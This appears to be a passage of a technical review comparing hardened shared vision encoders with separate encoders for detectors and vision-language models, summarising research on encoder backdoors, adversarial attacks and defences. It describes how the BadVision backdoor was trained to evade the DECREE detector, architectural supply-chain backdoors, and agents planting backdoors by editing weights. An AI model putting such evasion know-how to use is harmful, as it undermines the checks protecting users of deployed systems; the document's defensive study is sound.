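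Neural Cleanse can't be applied to BadVision, because the attacker's target is an image and there is no list of classes to search. DECREE avoids this problem by searching for a small pattern that makes the features of many images alike. It flags an encoder if the pattern's size is less than 0.1 of the maximum. DECREE flagged both encoders that Liu and Zhang altered with BadEncoder, but it did not flag the CLIP encoder altered with BadVision, which scored 0.220, almost the same as the original's 0.223.

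BadVision evades DECREE because Liu and Zhang also trained the encoder to respond normally to other patterns of this kind. Without that training, the score was 0.051 and DECREE would have detected the backdoor. A clean result from one detection method is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe, especially if the attacker knew about the method.

### Checking each image while the system runs

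*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggered images instead of inspecting the encoder in advance. It needs only the encoder and the image being tested, not a clean dataset or knowledge of the trigger. It divides the image into 256 squares and hides them one after another in random order until three quarters are hidden, computing the image's features at each step.

With an ordinary photograph, the features change gradually. With one that contains the trigger, they barely change at first, because the trigger determines most of the output. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, it stops working and the features change abruptly. A clustering algorithm groups the features from all the steps, using the distances among the first five to decide how close two vectors must be to be grouped together. If it finds more than one group, the method flags the image.

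The table gives the results for BadEncoder, BadVision and two other encoder backdoors, Drupe and BadCLIP.

| Backdoor | Encoder | Triggered images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 17.4 |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8 | 19.2 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 28.4 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8 | 25.8 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | 97.0 | 23.8 |

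The lower detection rate for Drupe is less serious than it looks because the trigger worked in only about half of the images the method missed. On BadVision, the two competing methods flagged 41% and 7% of the triggered images.

The main weakness of BackdoorIDS is false alarms. The LLaVA test had 100 triggered images and 1,900 clean ones. BackdoorIDS flagged 97 of the triggered images and about 452 of the clean ones, so only 18% of its alarms were correct. Triggers would probably be much rarer in normal use, and nearly every alarm would then be false. At the same false-alarm rate, a camera recording 30 frames a second would produce about seven false alarms a second. Larger squares can reduce false alarms. With 64 squares instead of 256, the method flagged 6.7% of clean images for the BadCLIP transformer, but caught only 86.4% of the triggered ones.

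The method also requires a lot of computation. Hiding three quarters of 256 squares takes about 190 encoder runs, while sharing an encoder between two components saves only one run per image. On LLaVA, the check added 3.2 seconds per image to the model's own 9.9 seconds. That might be acceptable for a language model that answers occasional questions, but not for a detector that has to process every frame. Strong JPEG compression can defeat the method. On the BadCLIP transformer, it could not detect triggered images at quality settings below 40.

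Huang and colleagues tested classification and captioning, but not object detection. Their method relies on the trigger dominating the features of the whole image. A trigger that only makes the detector report a nonexistent banana in a busy street scene might leave most of the features unchanged, so the method could miss it. *DetectViT* (2026) instead checks images using differences among a vision transformer's attention heads.

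### Checks before installing an encoder

The simplest precaution is to download the encoder from its original developer. Liu and colleagues note that verifying weights from the official site makes their attack much harder, and Jia and colleagues say that theirs works only if the victim uses an untrusted source. This precaution matters more as backdoors become easier to make. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant them in vision-language models by editing the weights, without any training. Checking the source offers no protection if the original developer is the attacker or someone has compromised the official release.

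A team that received its encoder from someone else, perhaps as part of a finished detector, can compare it with the official release. If the files should be identical, a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) will reveal any change. If the supplier converted the weights to another format or precision, the team can run both encoders on the same ordinary photographs and compare the features.

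This comparison could expose a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. On clean images, features from BadVision's altered encoders had an average cosine similarity to the originals' of about 0.95 for CLIP and 0.87 for EVA. Unchanged weights would give almost exactly 1, so the difference would be obvious, even though LLaVA's answers to questions had hardly changed. The test is much less useful for an encoder that the supplier openly fine-tuned, because fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes the features.

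The team should also compare the code that comes with the weights, because a check of the learned weights alone could miss a backdoor in the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor of this kind, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal features only when a particular word appears in the prompt. Briglia and colleagues showed that this can affect question answering, image search and image generation. Their triggers were all in text, so they would not affect a detector that has no text input.

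If there is no trusted release to compare against, the team can use other encoders as a reference. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) build on the observation that large encoders tend to represent the same images as similar, even when different developers trained them. They train a small network on clean images to check whether a suspect encoder's features fit those from trusted encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP. A triggered image should give a poor fit, because the trigger affects only the suspect encoder. The method needs no labels or examples of the trigger, and they tested it against more than ten backdoor attacks. But it must run at least one extra encoder on every image it checks, which cancels the computation saved by sharing.

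## Is it safer to harden one encoder or to keep two?

A detector can check a language model's description of an image. If the description of a street omits a pedestrian, the detector may still detect the pedestrian, and the system can slow the car or alert a person. This check works only if the two components seldom miss the same object. Engineers can make joint misses rarer by hardening the shared encoder, so that it is more difficult to mislead, or by giving each component its own encoder. Apparently nobody has compared these options on the same detector and language model, so the evidence comes from studies of language models, route planners and image classifiers.

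### How much is a second opinion worth?

Suppose the detector and the language model each miss 5% of pedestrians. If p is the share that the detector misses, and q is the share of those that the language model also misses, then

P(both miss) = p · q.

If the misses are independent, the language model misses 5% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, so 0.25% of all pedestrians are missed by both. If the language model instead misses 40% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, that share rises to 2%, and 200 out of 10,000 pedestrians go unreported instead of 25. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why testing each component separately isn't enough, because each one misses 5% in both cases.

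A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail together because they depend on the same faulty part. In this example, the encoder might lose 1.9% of pedestrians, so that neither the detection head nor the language model can find them, while each independently misses about 3.2% of the rest. That gives the same totals of 5% missed by each and 2% missed by both. Perfecting both the detection head and the language model would then lower the joint misses only from 2% to 1.9%, so any larger improvement has to come from the encoder.

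Using separate encoders doesn't guarantee that their failures will be independent. The classic evidence is a software experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and each version was run on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem. Similarly, a pedestrian in dark clothes at night may be difficult for any encoder that uses an ordinary camera.

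### Training an encoder on altered images

A hardened encoder can protect every component that uses its features. If it is the same size as the original, it also takes no more compute to run. The usual method is adversarial training. For each training image, the software searches for the small perturbation that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this method to CLIP and produced FARE, the hardened encoder that VEAttack later used to build more transferable attacks. If f is the original CLIP and f_h the hardened copy, training adjusts f_h to

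minimise max ‖f_h(x + δ) − f(x)‖² over all |δ| ≤ ε.

FARE trains the encoder to give an altered image the features that CLIP originally gave the unaltered one. This training needs no labels and keeps the new features close to the old ones, so components built on CLIP may be able to use FARE without retraining.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that staying close to CLIP also limits how robust an encoder can become. They compared FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder that other researchers had trained on altered images from a very large set of image-text pairs. They connected each encoder to the language model of LLaVA-1.5. They then used the complete system's weights to attack it, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy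 on four sets of questions.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, strongest attack | Questions, no attack (%) | Questions, strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the language model also trained on altered images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

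AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so its advantage doesn't come from extra parameters. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, averaged 100.0 on captioning without an attack, about the same as ordinary CLIP, and 44.2 under the strongest attack. So hardening doesn't have to reduce captioning quality much, but even the best of these models lost more than half its score under the strongest attack.

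The encoder stayed frozen in the last row of the table. When Malik and colleagues also updated the encoder during this training, the captioning score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, although performance on unaltered images improved slightly. A detection team that fine-tunes a shared, hardened encoder to improve its bounding boxes might therefore weaken the language model's protection. Training only the language side does not replace hardening the encoder. With ordinary CLIP, it reduced the captioning score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left it at zero under the strongest attack.

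Malik and colleagues did not test a detector, but one of their measurements suggests that the protection could extend to one. In the model with the hardened encoder and further training, the features of altered and unaltered images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP. Smaller changes in the features should generally disturb a detection head less. However, the team measured the features after the projector, under attacks designed for the language model. An attack designed for the detection head could still disrupt it with a small change in the features.

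### What hardening can cost

An encoder that resists altered images may be less accurate on ordinary ones. The experiments of Malik and colleagues don't show how much average precision a detector would lose, but their scores on POPE's object questions give some indication. The average F1 score was 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Further training of the language model raised the AdvXLCLIP-L score to 84.8. Accuracy at reading text also fell, from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. A detector also has to place the edges of a box, which neither test measures, so its loss could be larger or smaller.

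Bad weather may be a more serious problem. Malik and colleagues also measured how much COCO captioning scores fell under several kinds of image corruption. The table gives the percentage drop from the mildest of five severity levels to the most severe.

| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 22.7 |
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
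| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 47.0 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

AdvXLCLIP-L was slightly more robust than ordinary CLIP to noise and compression, but much less robust to fog, snow, low contrast and motion blur. Malik and colleagues emphasise its advantage over FARE, which holds for most corruptions, but the comparison with CLIP matters more to a team deciding whether to replace an ordinary encoder. The two encoders had nearly equal captioning scores on clean COCO images (120.3 and 121.3), so AdvXLCLIP-L's larger drop in fog probably means its captions were worse than CLIP's.

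Hardening a shared encoder against attacks may make it less reliable in fog, which is more common than attacks on a street camera. The detector and the language model could then both miss a van in the same fog. Before adopting such an encoder, a team would need to test both components on weather as well as on attacks.

### Checking for altered images instead

Another option is to leave the encoder unchanged and flag suspicious images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this with A4D, a method that needs no examples of attacks. A4D compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It then finds the weighted combination of these ten similarities that varies most across 200 ordinary images. A high value of this combination for a new image suggests tampering.

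Krakover and colleagues tested A4D against seven attacks on four image classifiers. For three of the classifiers, it ranked first or second among the compared methods on every attack. Some attacks were much harder to detect than others. A simpler method measures how close an image's vector is to the region where heavily altered images gather. It gave an altered image a more suspicious score than an ordinary one about 94% of the time for one standard attack, but only 66–67% of the time for two attacks that search for very small changes. Guessing would achieve 50%. A4D's phrases also worked least well on those two attacks.

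The check takes 0.0091 seconds per image on one graphics card when images arrive in batches, or about 110 images a second. It takes far less time than the backdoor check BackdoorIDS. If the shared encoder is CLIP, the system could reuse the vector it has already computed.

If the A4D check reuses the shared encoder, an attacker who has that encoder's weights could search for a perturbation that misleads the detector and the language model while keeping the A4D score normal. The attacks in these tests targeted other networks, not CLIP, so they did not cover this case. Running the check on a different encoder would make such an attack harder, but the system would then have two encoders.

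Malik and colleagues tried an even simpler defence, which adds random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. With ordinary CLIP, this raised the similarity between altered and unaltered features from 0.53 to 0.71 and restored much of the language model's performance. It helped even when the attacker optimised for the noise, but they say it is not robust against an attacker who knows the whole defence. In a shared system, the noise would affect both the detector and the language model, and its effect on bounding boxes is unknown.

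### Merging two encoders is different from keeping them apart

A system can use two encoders to give one language model better features, or it can keep them in separate components that can check each other. These arrangements have opposite effects on security.

*CoME-VL* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) merges the features of SigLIP 2 and a frozen DINOv3. For each SigLIP 2 token, the system gathers information from the DINOv3 tokens, giving more weight to those at similar positions, and adds the result to the original token. The language model therefore receives no extra tokens.

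Deria and colleagues built CoME-VL on Molmo, a single-encoder model. CoME-VL's accuracy was higher than Molmo's by an average of 4.9 points on charts, diagrams, tables and other images, and by an average of 5.4 points on counting and pointing. Counting accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.8%. The main comparisons don't include a version with SigLIP 2 alone, so DINOv3 may not account for the whole gain. But replacing DINOv3 with the original DINO lowered counting accuracy to 85.9%, which suggests that the quality of the extra encoder matters.

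These gains are in accuracy on ordinary images. To test how merging affects security, Malik and colleagues connected both CLIP and AdvXL-G, a large hardened encoder, to LLaVA. Under a moderately strong attack, the COCO captioning score was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, 8.4 with CLIP alone and 10.9 with both. Merging restored the accuracy that AdvXL-G had lost on ordinary images but removed nearly all its protection, because the attacker needed to disturb only the weaker encoder.

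When each encoder serves a separate model, an attack on one usually leaves the others working. Malik and colleagues tested this by altering images to attack one LLaVA model, then giving the same images to models with other encoders. The table gives COCO captioning scores, with pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Attack computed on | Model with CLIP | Model with FARE | Model with AdvXL-G |
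|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 46.6 |

An image that ruined the CLIP model's captions had almost no effect on the AdvXL-G model. If a detector used AdvXL-G's features in the same way, it could probably still find the van that the language model had missed. The main exception is FARE, which was derived from CLIP. Attacks on the FARE model also badly affected the CLIP model. All these models write text, so the table is evidence about encoders in general, not about detectors. An attacker who has both encoders' weights could also optimise against both, as the two-stage attack on CLIP and DenseCLIP did.

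### Do different encoders make different mistakes on ordinary images?

*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving systems, suggests that they do. The researchers trained separate route planners with the same design but different backbones. One used the features of a vision-language model that its developers had adapted to driving, and another used an ordinary vision transformer trained along with the planner.

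The features became more alike during training. On a similarity measure where 1 means the same geometry, the two backbones scored about 0.22, but the planners' internal vectors, taken just before the route output, scored about 0.54. Ang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the factors the planners shared from those specific to one planner. Planners trained on the shared factors alone scored 83.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. The score rose to 86.1 with the vision transformer's own factors added, 86.9 with the vision-language model's, and 87.5 with both.

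The planners also failed in different scenes. In 279 scenes, their scores differed by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vision-language planner scored higher in 176 of these scenes and the vision transformer in 103. The vision transformer scored higher in 55 of the 92 scenes with simple lane keeping, while the vision-language planner scored higher in 58 of the 78 at intersections and all 12 with hidden objects or dense clutter.

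The table shows what Ang and colleagues gained by combining them. In the rows marked "ideal choice", the benchmark picks the best route, which is impossible on a real road.

| Method | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer alone | 88.88 |
| Vision-language planner alone | 90.80 |
| Ideal choice among six routes from the vision-language planner | 91.95 |
| Ideal choice between one route from each planner | 93.58 |
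| Best method that chooses using internal features | 90.96 |
| Trained scorer that compares the two routes and mixtures of them | 92.10 |

One route from each planner offered more than six routes from the better planner. This is the strongest evidence here that different backbones can add something that repeated runs of one model do not. The methods based on internal features failed, which suggests that a cross-check should compare outputs. But the scorer that reached 92.10 has its own encoder, a small DINOv2, so that result depends on three encoders.

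The planners differed in pretraining, size and how they used the encoder, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of having separate encoders. It also measured routes, whereas the 5% example concerns missed objects. To estimate q, researchers would have to record which objects a detector and a language model each miss in the same photographs.

### Does a hallucination verifier need its own encoder?

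Verifiers test the cross-check more directly because they look for objects that a language model has invented. Two methods from 2026 get their evidence from different sources.

In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) check captions for hallucinated objects with OWL-ViT, a detector that has its own frozen encoder and searches for objects by name. For each object in a caption, their method (SSAV) gives the detector four phrasings, such as "bench" and "a photo of bench". It removes the object from the caption unless the detector's scores are high enough and the four searches lead to largely the same place in the image.

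*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VGD, a method that uses no extra encoder. As the language model writes an object's name, VGD measures how strongly each of the model's 1,024 attention heads attends to the image and to the first token of the sequence. A small linear classifier converts these measurements into a risk score. If the risk is high, the software goes back to just before the name, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue.

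The table gives results for captions by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The two teams' test conditions differed slightly.

| Verifier | Own encoder | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of all object mentions | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAV | Yes | 49.4% → 32.8% | 13.8% → 8.2% | 16% |
| VGD | No | 50.0% → 34.8% | 15.4% → 9.7% | 61% |

The improvements are similar, so a verifier doesn't need its own encoder to catch many ordinary hallucinations. One possible reason is that the language model often invents objects because they fit the sentence, even though the image features don't support them. A detector using the same features might catch those errors.

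An altered image or a backdoor, however, could make the encoder's features wrongly represent a motorcycle. The language model may then use those features as it would for a real motorcycle, and VGD could accept the word "motorcycle". SSAV's detector computes its own features, so it would be less likely to make the same error. Neither team tested its verifier on attacked images, so this is a prediction.

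Verification can also remove real objects. SSAV raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial split of POPE from 79.9% to 83.1%, but lowered it on the random split from 90.3% to 88.5%. In one experiment on difficult questions, a moderate setting corrected 240 answers but made 109 correct ones wrong. With a stronger setting, the share of real objects that the system reported fell from 84.9% to 72.1%. Requiring both components to agree reduces invented objects but increases missed ones. A car might do better to react when either component reports a pedestrian in the road, and accept more false alarms.

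### The price of separate encoders

In the earlier example with a 2-billion-parameter language model, giving each component its own encoder raises the computation per image by 36%. The extra encoders in these studies add a smaller percentage to running time. CoME-VL takes 1.52 seconds per sample, against 1.26 for Molmo (about 21% more), and SSAV adds 0.37 seconds to the 2.36 that LLaVA takes to produce a caption (about 16% more).

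A system can also run the slower model only when needed. In another design, Ang and colleagues start with the vision transformer's planner and call the vision-language planner only if the first route scores poorly, which happened in about 15% of scenes. The average time fell from about 280 to 150 milliseconds, and the score was 91.00, slightly above that of the vision-language planner alone. If the two planners' times add, a scene that needs only the vision transformer takes about 108 milliseconds and one that needs both takes about 390. The longest delays would therefore come in scenes where the first route scores poorly. A bad route from the faster planner would also go unchecked if it scored well.

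Ren and colleagues suggest reducing their verifier's computation by sharing visual features. But if the detector used LLaVA's features, it would no longer be an independent check on errors in LLaVA's encoder.

Another objection to keeping two encoders is that training them separately doesn't make them independent. Developers often train on similar images from the web, so a type of vehicle that is rare in one dataset may be rare in another. They also use similar methods. OWL-ViT, for instance, begins with contrastive training on images and captions, as CLIP does. The driving planners' vectors also became more alike when Ang and colleagues trained both for the same task. Choosing encoders with different training methods, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, may reduce the overlap, but both would still depend on the same camera. Waymo addresses that problem by using lidar and radar in one of its two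 encoders.

### Comparing the options by threat

The table compares a single hardened encoder shared by both components against two ordinary encoders, one for each component. It assumes that the system compares the two outputs.

| Threat | One hardened encoder | Two separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | Both components can lose the same object, and hardening may make fog and low contrast worse | Joint misses should be rarer, but a difficult scene can still defeat both |
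| Altered image | The attack does less damage, but a successful one can affect both components | An attack on one encoder usually leaves the other component working, unless the attacker targets both |
| Backdoor | One tampered file can affect both components | A trigger in one file should cause a disagreement, but the team has two files to check |
| Faulty update | Both components receive the changed features at once | The team can update one encoder and use the other component for comparison |

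The evidence for separate encoders is strongest when an attacker alters the images and knows only one of the encoders. The driving study also supports separate encoders for natural errors, but how much they would help with a detector and a language model is unknown.

For backdoors, the comparison rests mostly on reasoning. Hardening can't help if someone tampers with the encoder afterwards. If the encoder already contains a backdoor, the search for harmful perturbations during hardening might find a faint trigger like BadVision's, and the encoder might learn to ignore it. A backdoor triggered by a sticker on a van would probably survive, because the sticker changes the pixels far more than the search allows. Two encoders offer protection only if they come from different sources, and they make it more likely that at least one is compromised. If each download independently has a 1% chance of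 being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 1.99%, while the chance that both are is 0.01%.

Separate encoders offer no advantage against a faulty update if the team replaces both on the same day. A team with one shared encoder can get part of the benefit by running the old and new versions side by side for a trial period and comparing the detector's and language model's outputs under each version. This temporarily requires the resources of a second encoder, and it can reveal only what the update changed, not errors that both versions make.

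A team can also combine the approaches by hardening the shared encoder and running a small, unrelated detector on a fraction of the frames. At 30 frames a second, checking every tenth frame would mean running the small detector three times a second. It could catch a van that the shared encoder loses for several seconds in fog, but it could miss a pedestrian who is visible for only a few frames.
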